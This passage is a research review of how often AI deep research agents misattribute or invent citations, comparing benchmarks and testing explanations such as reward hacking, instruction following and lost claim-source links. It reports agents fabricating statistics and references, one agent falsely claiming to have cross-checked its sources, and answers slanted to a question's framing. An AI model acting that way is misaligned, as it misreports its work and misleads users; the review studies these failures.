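The starting points are the least certain part of this result. The researchers don't give the number of citations at each level, but the percentages suggest it could be small. 78.6% matches 11 out of 14, and 80.0% could be as few as 4 out of 5. With 11 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 92%.

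GPT-5.4's later scores are consistent with larger citation counts (98 at 10 calls and at least 120 at 150 calls), so its fall from 46% to 17% is unlikely to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6's scores are consistent with only 39 citations at 10 calls and possibly 38 or fewer at 150 calls, so its fall from 74% to 58% could be chance. Claude also scored lower in the main experiment (54.2%) than at any search limit in this one, which suggests that the choice of questions affects its score about as much as the search limit did.

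A system with a low limit also has less material to write about. The longer reports probably made more claims, and different ones, so the 17% doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would have misreported the same facts after a longer search.

### What counts as a failure

Onweller and colleagues' program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage. Suppose a paragraph on school streets opens with three sentences of background and ends with an injury figure and a citation. If the source gives the figure but none of the background, the program records one success and three failures.

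This rule never affects a model that cites after every sentence, so some of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 may come from where they put their citations.

The judge passes a sentence if the page supports it or is consistent with it, and fails it if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. A claim that the page doesn't mention breaks a rule requiring a supporting source for every claim, but it may still be true. So GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% doesn't mean that more than half of its statements were false, and the researchers don't report how many failures were contradictions.

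The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper states no limit for the fact check. If the same limit applied, any fact past that point counted as absent.

The fact-checking judge was calibrated through a manual review of 50 to 100 of its judgments, at most about seven per model, and no rate of agreement was reported. This makes the exact scores doubtful, but it threatens the main finding less, because the 46-point gap between GPT-5.4's rate of relevant pages and its rate of supported facts leaves a lot of room for error.

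### Two grids

*DeepTRACE* uses a method that can distinguish a wrong citation from a claim with no support at all. Its researchers collected answers to 303 questions from the public websites of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com, in ordinary search or deep research modes, on 27 August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

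For each answer they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. In the citation matrix $C$, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the factual support matrix $F$, a cell is 1 if a judge model finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Suppose an answer has three statements and three sources:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

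Two of the answer's four citations fall on cells where $F$ is also 1, so *citation accuracy* is 2/4. The answer cites two of the five supporting pairs in $F$, so *citation thoroughness* is 2/5.

Statement 2 is a misattribution because it cites source 2 when only source 3 supports it. A method that reads only the cited page would not find source 3.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Answers to debate questions that lack statements for either side |
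| Overconfident answer | One-sided answers in the most confident language |
| Relevant statements | Share of statements that address the question |
| Uncited sources | Share of listed sources that no statement cites |
| Unsupported statements | Share of relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Share of listed sources needed to back the supported statements |
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations whose source supports the statement |
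| Citation thoroughness | Share of supporting pairs that the answer cites |

The researchers summarise citation accuracy as 40% to 80%, but their results span a slightly wider range, from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary search to 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. Citation accuracy and thoroughness need to be measured together, because a system that cites every source for every statement will always be thorough. You.com's ARI, another research mode, listed 199 sources per answer on average and reached 96.8% thoroughness, but only 39.3% of its citations were accurate.

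The figures for unsupported statements look much worse, reaching 97.5% for Perplexity's deep research mode, but they may be unreliable. For three of the seven configurations in that table, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, so the researchers may have calculated one share from the other by mistake.

Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported statements also conflicts with its other scores. Its answers averaged 30 statements and about six citations, and 58% of its citations were accurate. That makes three or four accurate citations per answer, but if 97.5% of statements were unsupported, the average answer would have less than one supported statement.

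A report can have accurate citations and still be one-sided, and a reader could check every citation without learning what the report left out. The debate questions lean towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The share of deep research answers that gave only one side ranged from 54.7% (GPT-5) to 94.8% (Copilot), except for ARI, whose answers the researchers never classed as one-sided. When they asked GPT-5's agent why bottled water should be banned, and then why it should not, it argued for whichever side the question favoured. A one-sided answer is not always a fault, since someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water has arguably requested one side.

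### The same questions, rewritten

The highest published rates come from an older benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Experienced specialists wrote its 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. A judge model lists the statements in each report with the web addresses they cite, and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same address. It then reads the text of each cited page and decides whether it supports each statement that cites it.

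The benchmark reports the share of citations that pass (citation accuracy) and the average number that pass per report (effective citations). *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same two measures.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the highest citation accuracy, 94.0%, and Perplexity's search model Sonar Reasoning Pro had the lowest, 39.4%. Among deep research agents, Perplexity's had 90.2% accuracy and averaged 31 effective citations per report, while Gemini's had 81.4% accuracy and averaged 111. These averages imply that a typical Gemini report has roughly 137 citations, of which about 25 fail, and a typical Perplexity report has about 35, of which three or four fail.

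For *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had seven experts make the same 100 tasks more demanding. One original task was a one-line question about how "need for closure", a dislike of ambiguity, affects whether people accept misinformation. The new version requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words with a methodology, results and at least 30 references from peer-reviewed journals.

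On the same citation measures, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 57.1% for Gemini's agent, from 78.0% to 66.0% for OpenAI's, and from 90.2% to 5.25% for Perplexity's.

The researchers attribute the lower scores to the harder tasks. That is plausible for Gemini and OpenAI, though the products may also have changed in the meantime. It doesn't explain Perplexity's score well, because its effective citations per report barely changed, from 31 to 29. If only 5.25% of its citations passed, a typical report must have contained about 560 citations, up from 35. A change in how the program extracted citations from Perplexity's reports would explain this better than a sharp drop in the product's accuracy.

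### Details with no source behind them

Zhang and colleagues also classified what went wrong in about 1,000 reports. They used five language models to propose categories of failure, which human experts helped refine into 14. The largest category, at 19% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", where an agent makes up plausible methods, data or case histories. Another 16% were failures to gather enough outside information, and 9% were failures to verify sources before writing. These are shares of failures, so they don't mean that 19% of reports contained fabrications.

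For example, the model Kimi K2 wrote in an essay on the investors Duan Yongping, Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger that Duan's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. The researchers call the figure "likely fabricated" because Duan invests privately and such records aren't generally public, though they don't prove it is false. The word "audited" and the decimal place make the figure look well sourced, but a reader has no obvious way to check it.

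Real sources can also give false reassurance when an agent cites them but ignores what they contain. In a report on contact strips for metro trains, Gemini's agent cited a 2023 paper about wear on a line in Guangzhou, but it estimated the market using a replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. A support check that compares each sentence only with its own citation could pass both sentences, because the error is the choice of source for the calculation.

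Another agent submitted 24 references and claimed to have cross-checked them all. Several had dead or non-existent addresses, and at least one was a type of article the task did not allow.

### Citing the right document

A citation can support its claim and still be a poor choice. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, tests whether reports cite the primary documents that specialists expect. Its 100 tasks are based on users' requests to Perplexity's research product. Experts wrote about 39 marking criteria for each task, about five of which concern citations. For a report on school streets, such a criterion might require citing the council's own evaluation rather than a newspaper's summary of it.

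Scores for citation quality ranged from 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with search to 64.6% for Perplexity's agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. A system could score badly even if every citation supported the claim attached to it.

Perplexity's product came first on the company's own benchmark, which is a reason for caution. But some of the design worked against the company. The researchers picked requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and they sent a task back for revision if Perplexity scored above 90% on it.

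The scores depended heavily on which model graded the reports. The leading system's overall score on the same reports was 50.4% with GPT-5.2 as judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers describe the ranking as stable, and the top four systems did stay in order, but lower down, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 under one judge and lost to it under the other two.

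### Why the published rates disagree

Three products appear in four of these studies:

| Deep research agent | Du and colleagues | *DeepTRACE* | Zhang and colleagues | *DRACO* (citation quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 5.25% | 64.6% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 57.1% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 66.0% | 45.8% |

Perplexity ranks first in two studies and OpenAI in the other two, so someone choosing a product from one column could choose differently using another. Gemini's 50.3% is uncertain because the text of *DeepTRACE* gives 40.3%.

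The unit of judgment alone can change a score substantially. Onweller and colleagues would score the paragraph with three uncited background sentences and one cited injury figure 1 out of 4. *DeepTRACE* would give it a citation accuracy of 1 out of 1, because only the last sentence has a citation, and would count any unsupported background under a separate measure. Du and colleagues would probably also give it 1 out of 1, depending on which statements the judge model links to the cited URL.

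All three methods check one source at a time, so they could fail citations for claims that combine sources. Suppose a report says that injuries fell faster in one town than in its neighbour, and cites an evaluation from each. Neither evaluation alone supports the comparison, so both citations could fail. Liu and colleagues' citation recall would pass the claim because it checks the sources together.

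Studies also differ in the source text they give their judges. An agent may have read the full text of a paywalled article when the checking program can reach only the abstract, so a sound citation fails. *DeepTRACE* excludes the pages that couldn't be retrieved, about 15% of the total, from any measure that needs the text. Onweller and colleagues count an unreachable page as a failed link, even if the site merely blocked their program.

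A yes-or-no verdict also can't record partial support, so a strict judge fails a long sentence over one unconfirmed detail. *DeepTRACE*'s judge could answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the support matrix has only two values, and the paper doesn't explain which one a "partial" answer receives.

How often sources fail to support claims also depends on the question. A short factual question may need one easily found page, while a request for 6,000 words and 30 journal articles pushes an agent to make more claims than it has evidence for. Onweller and colleagues mixed tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* with questions from BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate answers, so their scores don't match any single kind of use.

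Products also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's agent ran on GPT-5 in *DeepTRACE* but on the older o3 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and in *DRACO*. *DRBench Pro* (2026), another benchmark of such agents, warns that comparisons must account for settings, model versions and definitions. The newest models with scores here are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have successors, whose rates could be better or worse.

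## Why do assistants invent sources and misreport real ones?

Researchers have three main explanations. A model may fail to recall a suitable reference and generate a plausible one instead. Its training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources were real. Or an assistant may find good evidence but lose the record of which source it came from when passing notes from one step to the next.

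All three explanations can be true of the same system. Researchers have tested the memory and training explanations mainly on models that cite without searching, so that evidence is most relevant to invented citations. They have studied the lost links in assistants that search, where the usual fault is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

### Citing what the model doesn't remember

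If models invent references because they lack real ones, they should do worse when a request goes further beyond what they learned in training. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. They checked 108,000 references against the OpenAlex catalogue and had GPT-5.4 mini search the web when that check was inconclusive.

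All nine models were less accurate when asked for 15 references than when asked for 5. The best, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, got 10.5% of its references fully right in the short lists and 8.0% in the long ones, or about one reference per list of 15. Accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then fell sharply, as one would expect if a model starts with the papers it has memorized best.

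Many of the faulty references misreported real papers. In the long lists, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave a correct title 40.2% of the time but correct authors only 13.1% of the time, so at least 27% of its references had a real paper's title with the wrong authors.

Zhao, Tang and Qian gave their four models 144 research questions under five prompts, again without search. The table shows the share of references that their program could confirm.

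| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, 5 references | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Only papers from a given range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey of the literature, 8 references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claims of access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three constraints, 8 references | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

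Limiting references to a range of years did more harm than any other single constraint. Claude Sonnet's confirmed share fell by more than two thirds, and the share that the program labelled fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. Claude still supplied five references per question in the required format, and only 1.5% fell outside the permitted years. A program that checked only the format, number and dates of the references would have passed almost all of them.

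All the date ranges ended in 2025, and the median range covered five years. The prompts therefore asked for recent papers, which the models had probably seen least of in training. That fits the idea that the models lacked the references. But the researchers didn't try an older range, such as 1990 to 1995, so the experiment can't show whether recent dates caused the trouble or any date limit would have.

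The survey prompt helped Claude Sonnet and hurt the two small open models, although it asked all of them for more references. Claude may simply have had more real papers to draw on, especially if a survey calls for well-known work. (GPT-4o's small decline could be chance.)

Missing knowledge can explain why a reference is wrong, but not why the model writes one at all. A person who can't recall a study of school streets can say so, and Claude could likewise have given two references instead of five.

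Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal state differs between right and wrong details. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A classifier trained on one kind of detail, such as author names, could usually distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong entry above a random right one, was between 0.81 and 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained on authors was almost useless on titles or years, so they found no general signal that a detail was made up.

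The classifiers read the activations as the model processed a finished reference, so they don't show that the signal was there before the model wrote the reference. But when Chen and colleagues turned down a small set of neurons linked to the errors, the model's references became more accurate, and when they turned the same neurons up, the references became less accurate. Some of the errors therefore depend on how the model uses what it has learned, as well as on what it never learned.

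### When a guess pays

Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute such guessing to how people train and score models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarises their argument that the usual scoring rules reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, and that a model therefore does best by answering even when it has no basis for an answer.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected score from guessing is

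$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is positive only when $p > c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Citations can make the incentive worse. If a grader rewards sources without looking them up, an invented reference scores as well as a real one, even when it has no chance of being right. This would be *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

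Naboulsi tested this idea in a pre-registered study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. The study's 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works, and a third for works that don't exist, so any citation given for those must be wrong.

The models were 12 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from three families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each family has a *base model*, trained only to continue text, and three later versions that have had *post-training*, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. None of them could search. Each model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. The first prompt was neutral, and the second asked for at least two academic citations.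 The third said it was better to admit uncertainty than to give a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints. The table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original 12 checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
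| Post-trained, original 12 | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base, all 15 checkpoints | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 points |
| Post-trained, all 15 | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 points |

Asking for citations therefore raised invention by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in base models with 12 checkpoints, and by 41.5 points more with 15. Most of the drop comes from one added checkpoint, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. Its invention rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when it was asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

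Base models mostly don't give citations when asked, so they have fewer chances to invent them, but they aren't more careful. The base version of OLMo 2 gave a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished model.

The gaps of 47.8 and 41.5 points also depend on a correction. Under the registered plan, a citation counted as real if it matched a catalogue entry, and only the remaining citations went to a language model that could search the web. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of the catalogue matches by hand, only 12 were right. Naboulsi then had the language model re-examine 6,852 of the accepted citations. Without that correction, the gaps are 33.5 and 28.9 points.

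### More citations or worse ones?

Length alone can't explain why a request for citations leads to more invented ones, though such a request may produce longer answers with more room for mistakes. Among the original post-trained checkpoints, the prompt asking for citations led to more answers with an invented citation than the prompt asking for a long answer did, by 28.4 points with the correction and 12.6 without it.

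The number of citations accounts for a good part of the problem. Naboulsi counts an answer as faulty if even one of its citations is invented, so a model that cites more will fail more often at the same accuracy per citation. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being invented, 40% of answers with one citation will fail and 64% of answers with two. Across the original 12 checkpoints, answers averaged 1.48 citations when the prompt asked for citations and 0.97 when it asked for length.

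Adjusting for the number of citations considerably reduced the gap between post-trained and base models. In the set of 15, the odds ratio (1 means no effect) fell from 6.75 to 2.28, or to 1.48 without the correction. The adjusted figure doesn't isolate how much less accurate each citation became, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that post-training mainly changes whether a model cites. They compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-30B using a format that required both to fill in references. In lists of 15, the base version got 2.3% fully right and the trained version 3.1%. This is only one pair of models, but it fits Naboulsi's finding that base models rarely cite. A base model may recall the literature about as badly as its trained version, with fewer visible errors because it rarely cites.

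### Did the reward cause it?

Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent citations because training rewards answers that look sourced, post-training should increase invention most on questions about obscure works. This is because the model probably can't recall these works, but a real answer exists and a convincing citation would look right. On these questions, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works.

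The original design had only a 73% chance of detecting the extra rise in invention for obscure works that Naboulsi had registered. Using 15 checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, but the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction: for each step of post-training, the odds of invention rose 0.93 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones. The 95% confidence interval, 0.86 to 1.01, almost rules out the predicted extra rise.

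The timing is awkward for the reward explanation too. Most of the rise had already happened after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The later stages, which train on preferences between answers or on explicit rewards, added less. A model can learn from examples that good answers have references without anyone rewarding it for a fake one. (The examples may themselves reflect somebody's taste for references, so this doesn't rule reward out.)

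Naboulsi also built an artificial grader that scored answers only on the number of citations, whether they had the usual format, and whether their authors and venues looked plausible. It rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 51.6%, close to even, when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that never checks sources would therefore favour the models that invent more, mainly because they cite more. This shows that using such a grader to reward models could encourage invention, but not that the developers of these models did so.

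Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models may invent citations simply because they follow instructions. When someone asks for two citations, such a model will produce two even if it can't look anything up. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to change the reward during training and see whether invention changes with it.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences between prompts. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the pipeline caught 78% of the invented ones, and 22% of the citations it called invented were real. Naboulsi labelled the whole sample alone. The language model's verdicts also shifted partway through the study, when the share of citations it called invented rose from 37% to 49% and did not come back down.

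### Doing as the prompt asks

The other experiments give some support to the instruction-following explanation. Claude Sonnet kept to the date range and the required number of references even when it had few real papers to offer. In Naboulsi's study, an instruction also made the models cite less. When told to prefer admitting uncertainty, they included a citation in 31.9% of answers, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

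Asking for a fixed number of references can be a particularly bad instruction. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) asked the open model GPT-OSS-20B for DOIs without giving it a search tool. Under lenient rules, it tended to give none. When the prompt demanded exactly three, the model produced correctly structured lists and hedged them with doubt, but the identifiers couldn't be trusted. A missing DOI is easy to notice, while three well-formed but unreliable ones would pass any check limited to number and format.

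Ahmed and colleagues tested only one model. Still, a developer whose prompt demands "at least five sources per section" takes a clear risk, because an assistant that has found only three cannot comply honestly.

Assistants with search also guess when they should decline. Zhan and colleagues gave six deep research agents 25 questions that had answers and 25 altered to have none. Gemini's agent never rejected an altered question. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of them but failed on every question that had an answer. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each kind. A benchmark with only answerable questions would rank Salesforce's agent last and give it no credit for its refusals. Kalai and colleagues describe how such scoring encourages guessing, but this experiment doesn't show that it caused the agents' behaviour.

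### Losing the link between claim and source

An assistant with search should have less need to guess, because it can copy references from its results. But the text may pass through several models before it reaches the reader. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced faults through the open-source systems AI-Q (Nvidia), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

In each system, *searchers* condense the pages they find, *researchers* turn this material into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. (In MS-Agent a *reporter* drafts the chapters first.) Hirsch and colleagues compared what each component wrote with what it had received. They sorted the faults into four types, shown here with the school streets report:

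| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes give a 23% fall in injuries in one town, and the report claims it for every town |
| Reliance on uncited input | The 23% was in the notes without a source, and the report uses it anyway |
| Uncited output | The notes gave a source for the 23%, and the report drops it |
| Insufficient citations | The report compares two towns but keeps the source for only one |

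In the last two cases, the assistant had the evidence and its source together but lost the connection between them while writing. Checking the finished report would reveal an unsupported or uncited claim, but not that the right source was in the notes.

The researchers ran the systems on 20 tasks, sampled sentences from each component, and used GPT-5 mini to grade them. On a test of 50 sentences, its labels matched the human consensus 76% of the time.

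| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts copied from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The percentages are the share of sampled items with a mistake. AI-Q's planner, which is not in the table, made mistakes in 22.0%. Components that handled one document at a time did best. AI-Q's searcher wrote each summary from all the pages that a query returned, and 62.0% of the sampled sentences had a mistake. MS-Agent's searcher summarised one page at a time and made almost no mistakes. Many of the mistakes seem to happen when a component combines sources, although the systems also use different models.

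Hirsch and colleagues then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults started with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researchers, even though the researchers made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that much of what the researchers write never reaches the report.

The tracing method probably also exaggerates the orchestrator's share, because it starts with the component that wrote the final text and stops at the first fault it finds. Suppose a researcher invents the 23% figure and attaches a source to it, and the orchestrator then drops the source. The method attributes the error only to the orchestrator, although restoring the citation wouldn't make the figure true.

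About 31% of the faults in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. The rest were missing or incomplete citations, or reliance on notes that had no source. Only about 11% of the faults in MS-Agent's reports were hallucinations. Some of its reports cited the ID numbers of the reporter's notes instead of the original documents, so a reader couldn't trace those citations to any source.

In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the faults were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attributed to a source that didn't contain it. Every component of TrajectoryKit runs on GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the experiment with three DOIs, while the other two systems use a stronger model for the orchestrator. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's strength determines which kind of fault is most common, but they didn't test this by swapping models within a system.

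Two changes to AI-Q were tested, each on 50 tasks. In one, the orchestrator received extracts from the pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. In the other, a new line in the prompt told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and the share rose to 69.6%. Both gains are consistent with the notes breaking the link between claims and sources. But each average has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points could be partly or wholly due to chance.

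### Lost links or missing evidence?

Zhan and colleagues' study of whole research runs gives a rough idea of how often the right source was available. Of all the claims each agent made, including those in its intermediate notes, 9.8% to 15.1% had no support in anything the agent had retrieved, and another 7.5% to 21.4% cited the wrong document. Wrong citations accounted for about a third of the two kinds of error combined for OpenAI's agent, about half for Gemini's and two thirds for Salesforce's.

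Lost links and unsupported writing therefore each explain a large part of the problem. The split may understate the lost links in final reports, because an uncited claim in an agent's notes can't count as citing the wrong document. The rates don't show how often these errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose 75 of the 100 questions for having provoked many errors in two other agents, and the other 25 are the altered questions that have no answer.

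The researchers also looked at whether one error leads to another. For Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that seemed to trigger later ones came in the first third of the run. This suggests that an early mistake in the notes can spread through the rest of the work. The evidence is indirect, because they linked two claims when the earlier one implied the later one, so they couldn't distinguish an error that caused another from a false figure that the agent simply repeated. For every agent with a visible plan, fewer than 2% of planned steps, such as a new search, rested on an earlier error.

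The agents used less of what they found later in a run, even when the later pages were more relevant. An agent working on the councillor's report could build its account on the first news stories it finds and neglect the council's own evaluation, which turns up an hour later. Zhan and colleagues also report that agents neglect evidence that appears in few places. Among the most relevant material, agents ignored 83.6% of the small groups of similar passages and 74.4% of the large groups. Some of that gap probably arises because a group counts as used if the agent draws on any passage in it, and a large group has more passages to draw on.

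### How much of each source the writer sees

Even when a citation points to the right page, the model that writes the claim may have received only a few lines of it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested the effect of giving a model more text. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote cited answers to 63 research questions on a laptop, using a fixed collection of 1,062 papers. Chaganti varied how much of each paper the model received, from the first 400 characters to the first 1,500, and whether the papers came from a search or from the reference list of a real paper on the same question.

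| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, papers from search | Claims supported, papers from the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

More text helped in both cases, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. With too little text, the model seems to have filled the gaps with details the paper didn't contain. Scores from a second automatic judge also rose, from 44% to 61% with searched papers and from 42% to 65% with listed ones. The two judges disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, and nobody compared either with human readers on these papers.

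GPT-5.6 Luna's snippets have a median length of 585 characters, which falls in the part of the range where the small model gained most. A much stronger model might handle short snippets better, for example by claiming less, but nobody has repeated Chaganti's experiment with such a model.

More text doesn't always improve citations. Chaganti cites an earlier study, *WebCiteS* (2024), in which citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected extracts. The two results are compatible if having the right passage matters more than the amount of text. The first 400 characters of a paper hold little beyond its title and the start of its abstract, so a longer opening also adds new kinds of content. Chaganti didn't test passages from the middle of a paper, which would have separated the effect of length from that of position.

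The result also doesn't contradict the finding that agents misreport more when they make more searches. Extra searches give a model more sources to keep apart, whereas Chaganti gave it more of each source.

Giving the model more of each paper's text did not improve its choice of sources. It still cited about 40% of the papers on the reference lists, mainly because the search found only 43% of them. The model cited more than 90% of the papers the search found. An assistant with search can therefore lack the right reference, just as a model working from memory can, and it may then cite a real but less suitable paper.

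## Can an assistant be built so that it cites only what it has retrieved?

An assistant can be built to cite only what it has retrieved if ordinary code writes the references and the language model only chooses among them. Such a system can prevent almost all invented citations and ensure that every quotation matches its source word for word, but it can't ensure that a source supports the claim it is cited for.

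### A closed list of sources

The simplest design is a closed list. As in the *DEEPRUBRIC* prompt, each retrieved passage has an identifier, and the model may cite a passage only by writing its identifier. Suppose the councillor's assistant has retrieved a council evaluation (P1), a news story (P2) and a traffic count (P3). It writes that injuries near the schools fell by 23% and puts P1 after the sentence. Code then replaces P1 with the title, date and address that the system stored when it fetched the page. A citation to P9 would fail the lookup in the evidence log.

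The model therefore never has to reproduce a title or a web address. It can still cite P2 for a figure that comes from P1, and the lookup will pass because both are on the list. Longer, random identifiers would catch some copying errors, since a miscopied one would rarely match another source, but they wouldn't help when the model picks the wrong source.

Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, describe a closed list in an assistant for photonics research. Once the assistant has drafted an answer, the system goes through five steps:

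1. It gives every source one standard identifier, which is its DOI, its ISBN or a code computed from its web address.
2. It matches the citations in the draft to these identifiers.
3. It rejects any citation whose identifier is missing from the session's evidence table.
4. It produces a table that links each claim to at least one supporting passage and gives the passage's position in the source.
5. It releases the answer with its references, or declines to answer.

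If a check fails, the system goes back to the beginning once or declines.

Step 3 is a plain lookup and can be fully reliable. Step 2 is riskier if the draft contains ordinary references, because a loose match could replace an invented reference with a real one that has a similar title. Having the model write identifiers from the start avoids this. Step 4 depends on a support check.

The value of a closed list also depends on what the system puts on it. The photonics assistant can save a finished session, including its own answers, to the database it searches. Unless the developer excludes those answers, the assistant could later retrieve one and treat it as evidence.

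The list limits which sources an answer can cite, but not which claims it can make. The prompt for the final answer tells the model to use the provided context "and your own expertise", so an answer can include claims from the model's memory, either with no citation or with a citation to a listed source that doesn't contain them.

Bhavsar and colleagues list the rate of fabricated references as one of their measures but do not report it. They compared the assistant's references with those in the model answers to 60 questions and found an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.52 out of 1. The assistant often cited different sources from those expected, even though it could cite only sources in its evidence table.

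### Placeholders, and rules that exist only in the prompt

An assistant that can cite only from a closed list of sources needs an honest way to leave a gap when the report has to cover something that none of them discusses. One option is a visible placeholder in the text that describes the missing evidence, such as "to be added: injury counts from before the closures".

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) tested whether models would use placeholders under pressure. They gave two OpenAI models four real papers and asked for a literature review on six subtopics, each with at least one citation. None of the four papers covered the last two subtopics. GPT-4o mini did three such tasks ten times each, and GPT-5.2 did them five times each, under each of two prompts.

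The open prompt let the model cite any literature but required an arXiv identifier for every citation. The restricted prompt allowed only the four papers and required the model to mark unsupported subtopics with a placeholder. A program checked every identifier against arXiv's records. It counted a citation as false if the identifier didn't exist or the author or year was wrong.

| Model and prompt | False citations | Uncovered subtopics marked with a placeholder |
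|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, open | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o mini, restricted | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2, open | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2, restricted | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

With the open prompt, GPT-4o mini wrote about the uncovered subtopics without the required citations. GPT-5.2 included citations, some of them false. Only 7 of its 34 false citations had identifiers that didn't exist. The other 27 had real identifiers with the wrong author or year, so a check that only confirmed that the identifier existed would have accepted them.

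The 25% rate understates how unreliable GPT-5.2's memory was. Of its 135 citations, 60 were to the supplied papers. It gave the other 75 from memory, and of these, 41 were to real papers and 34, or 45%, were false.

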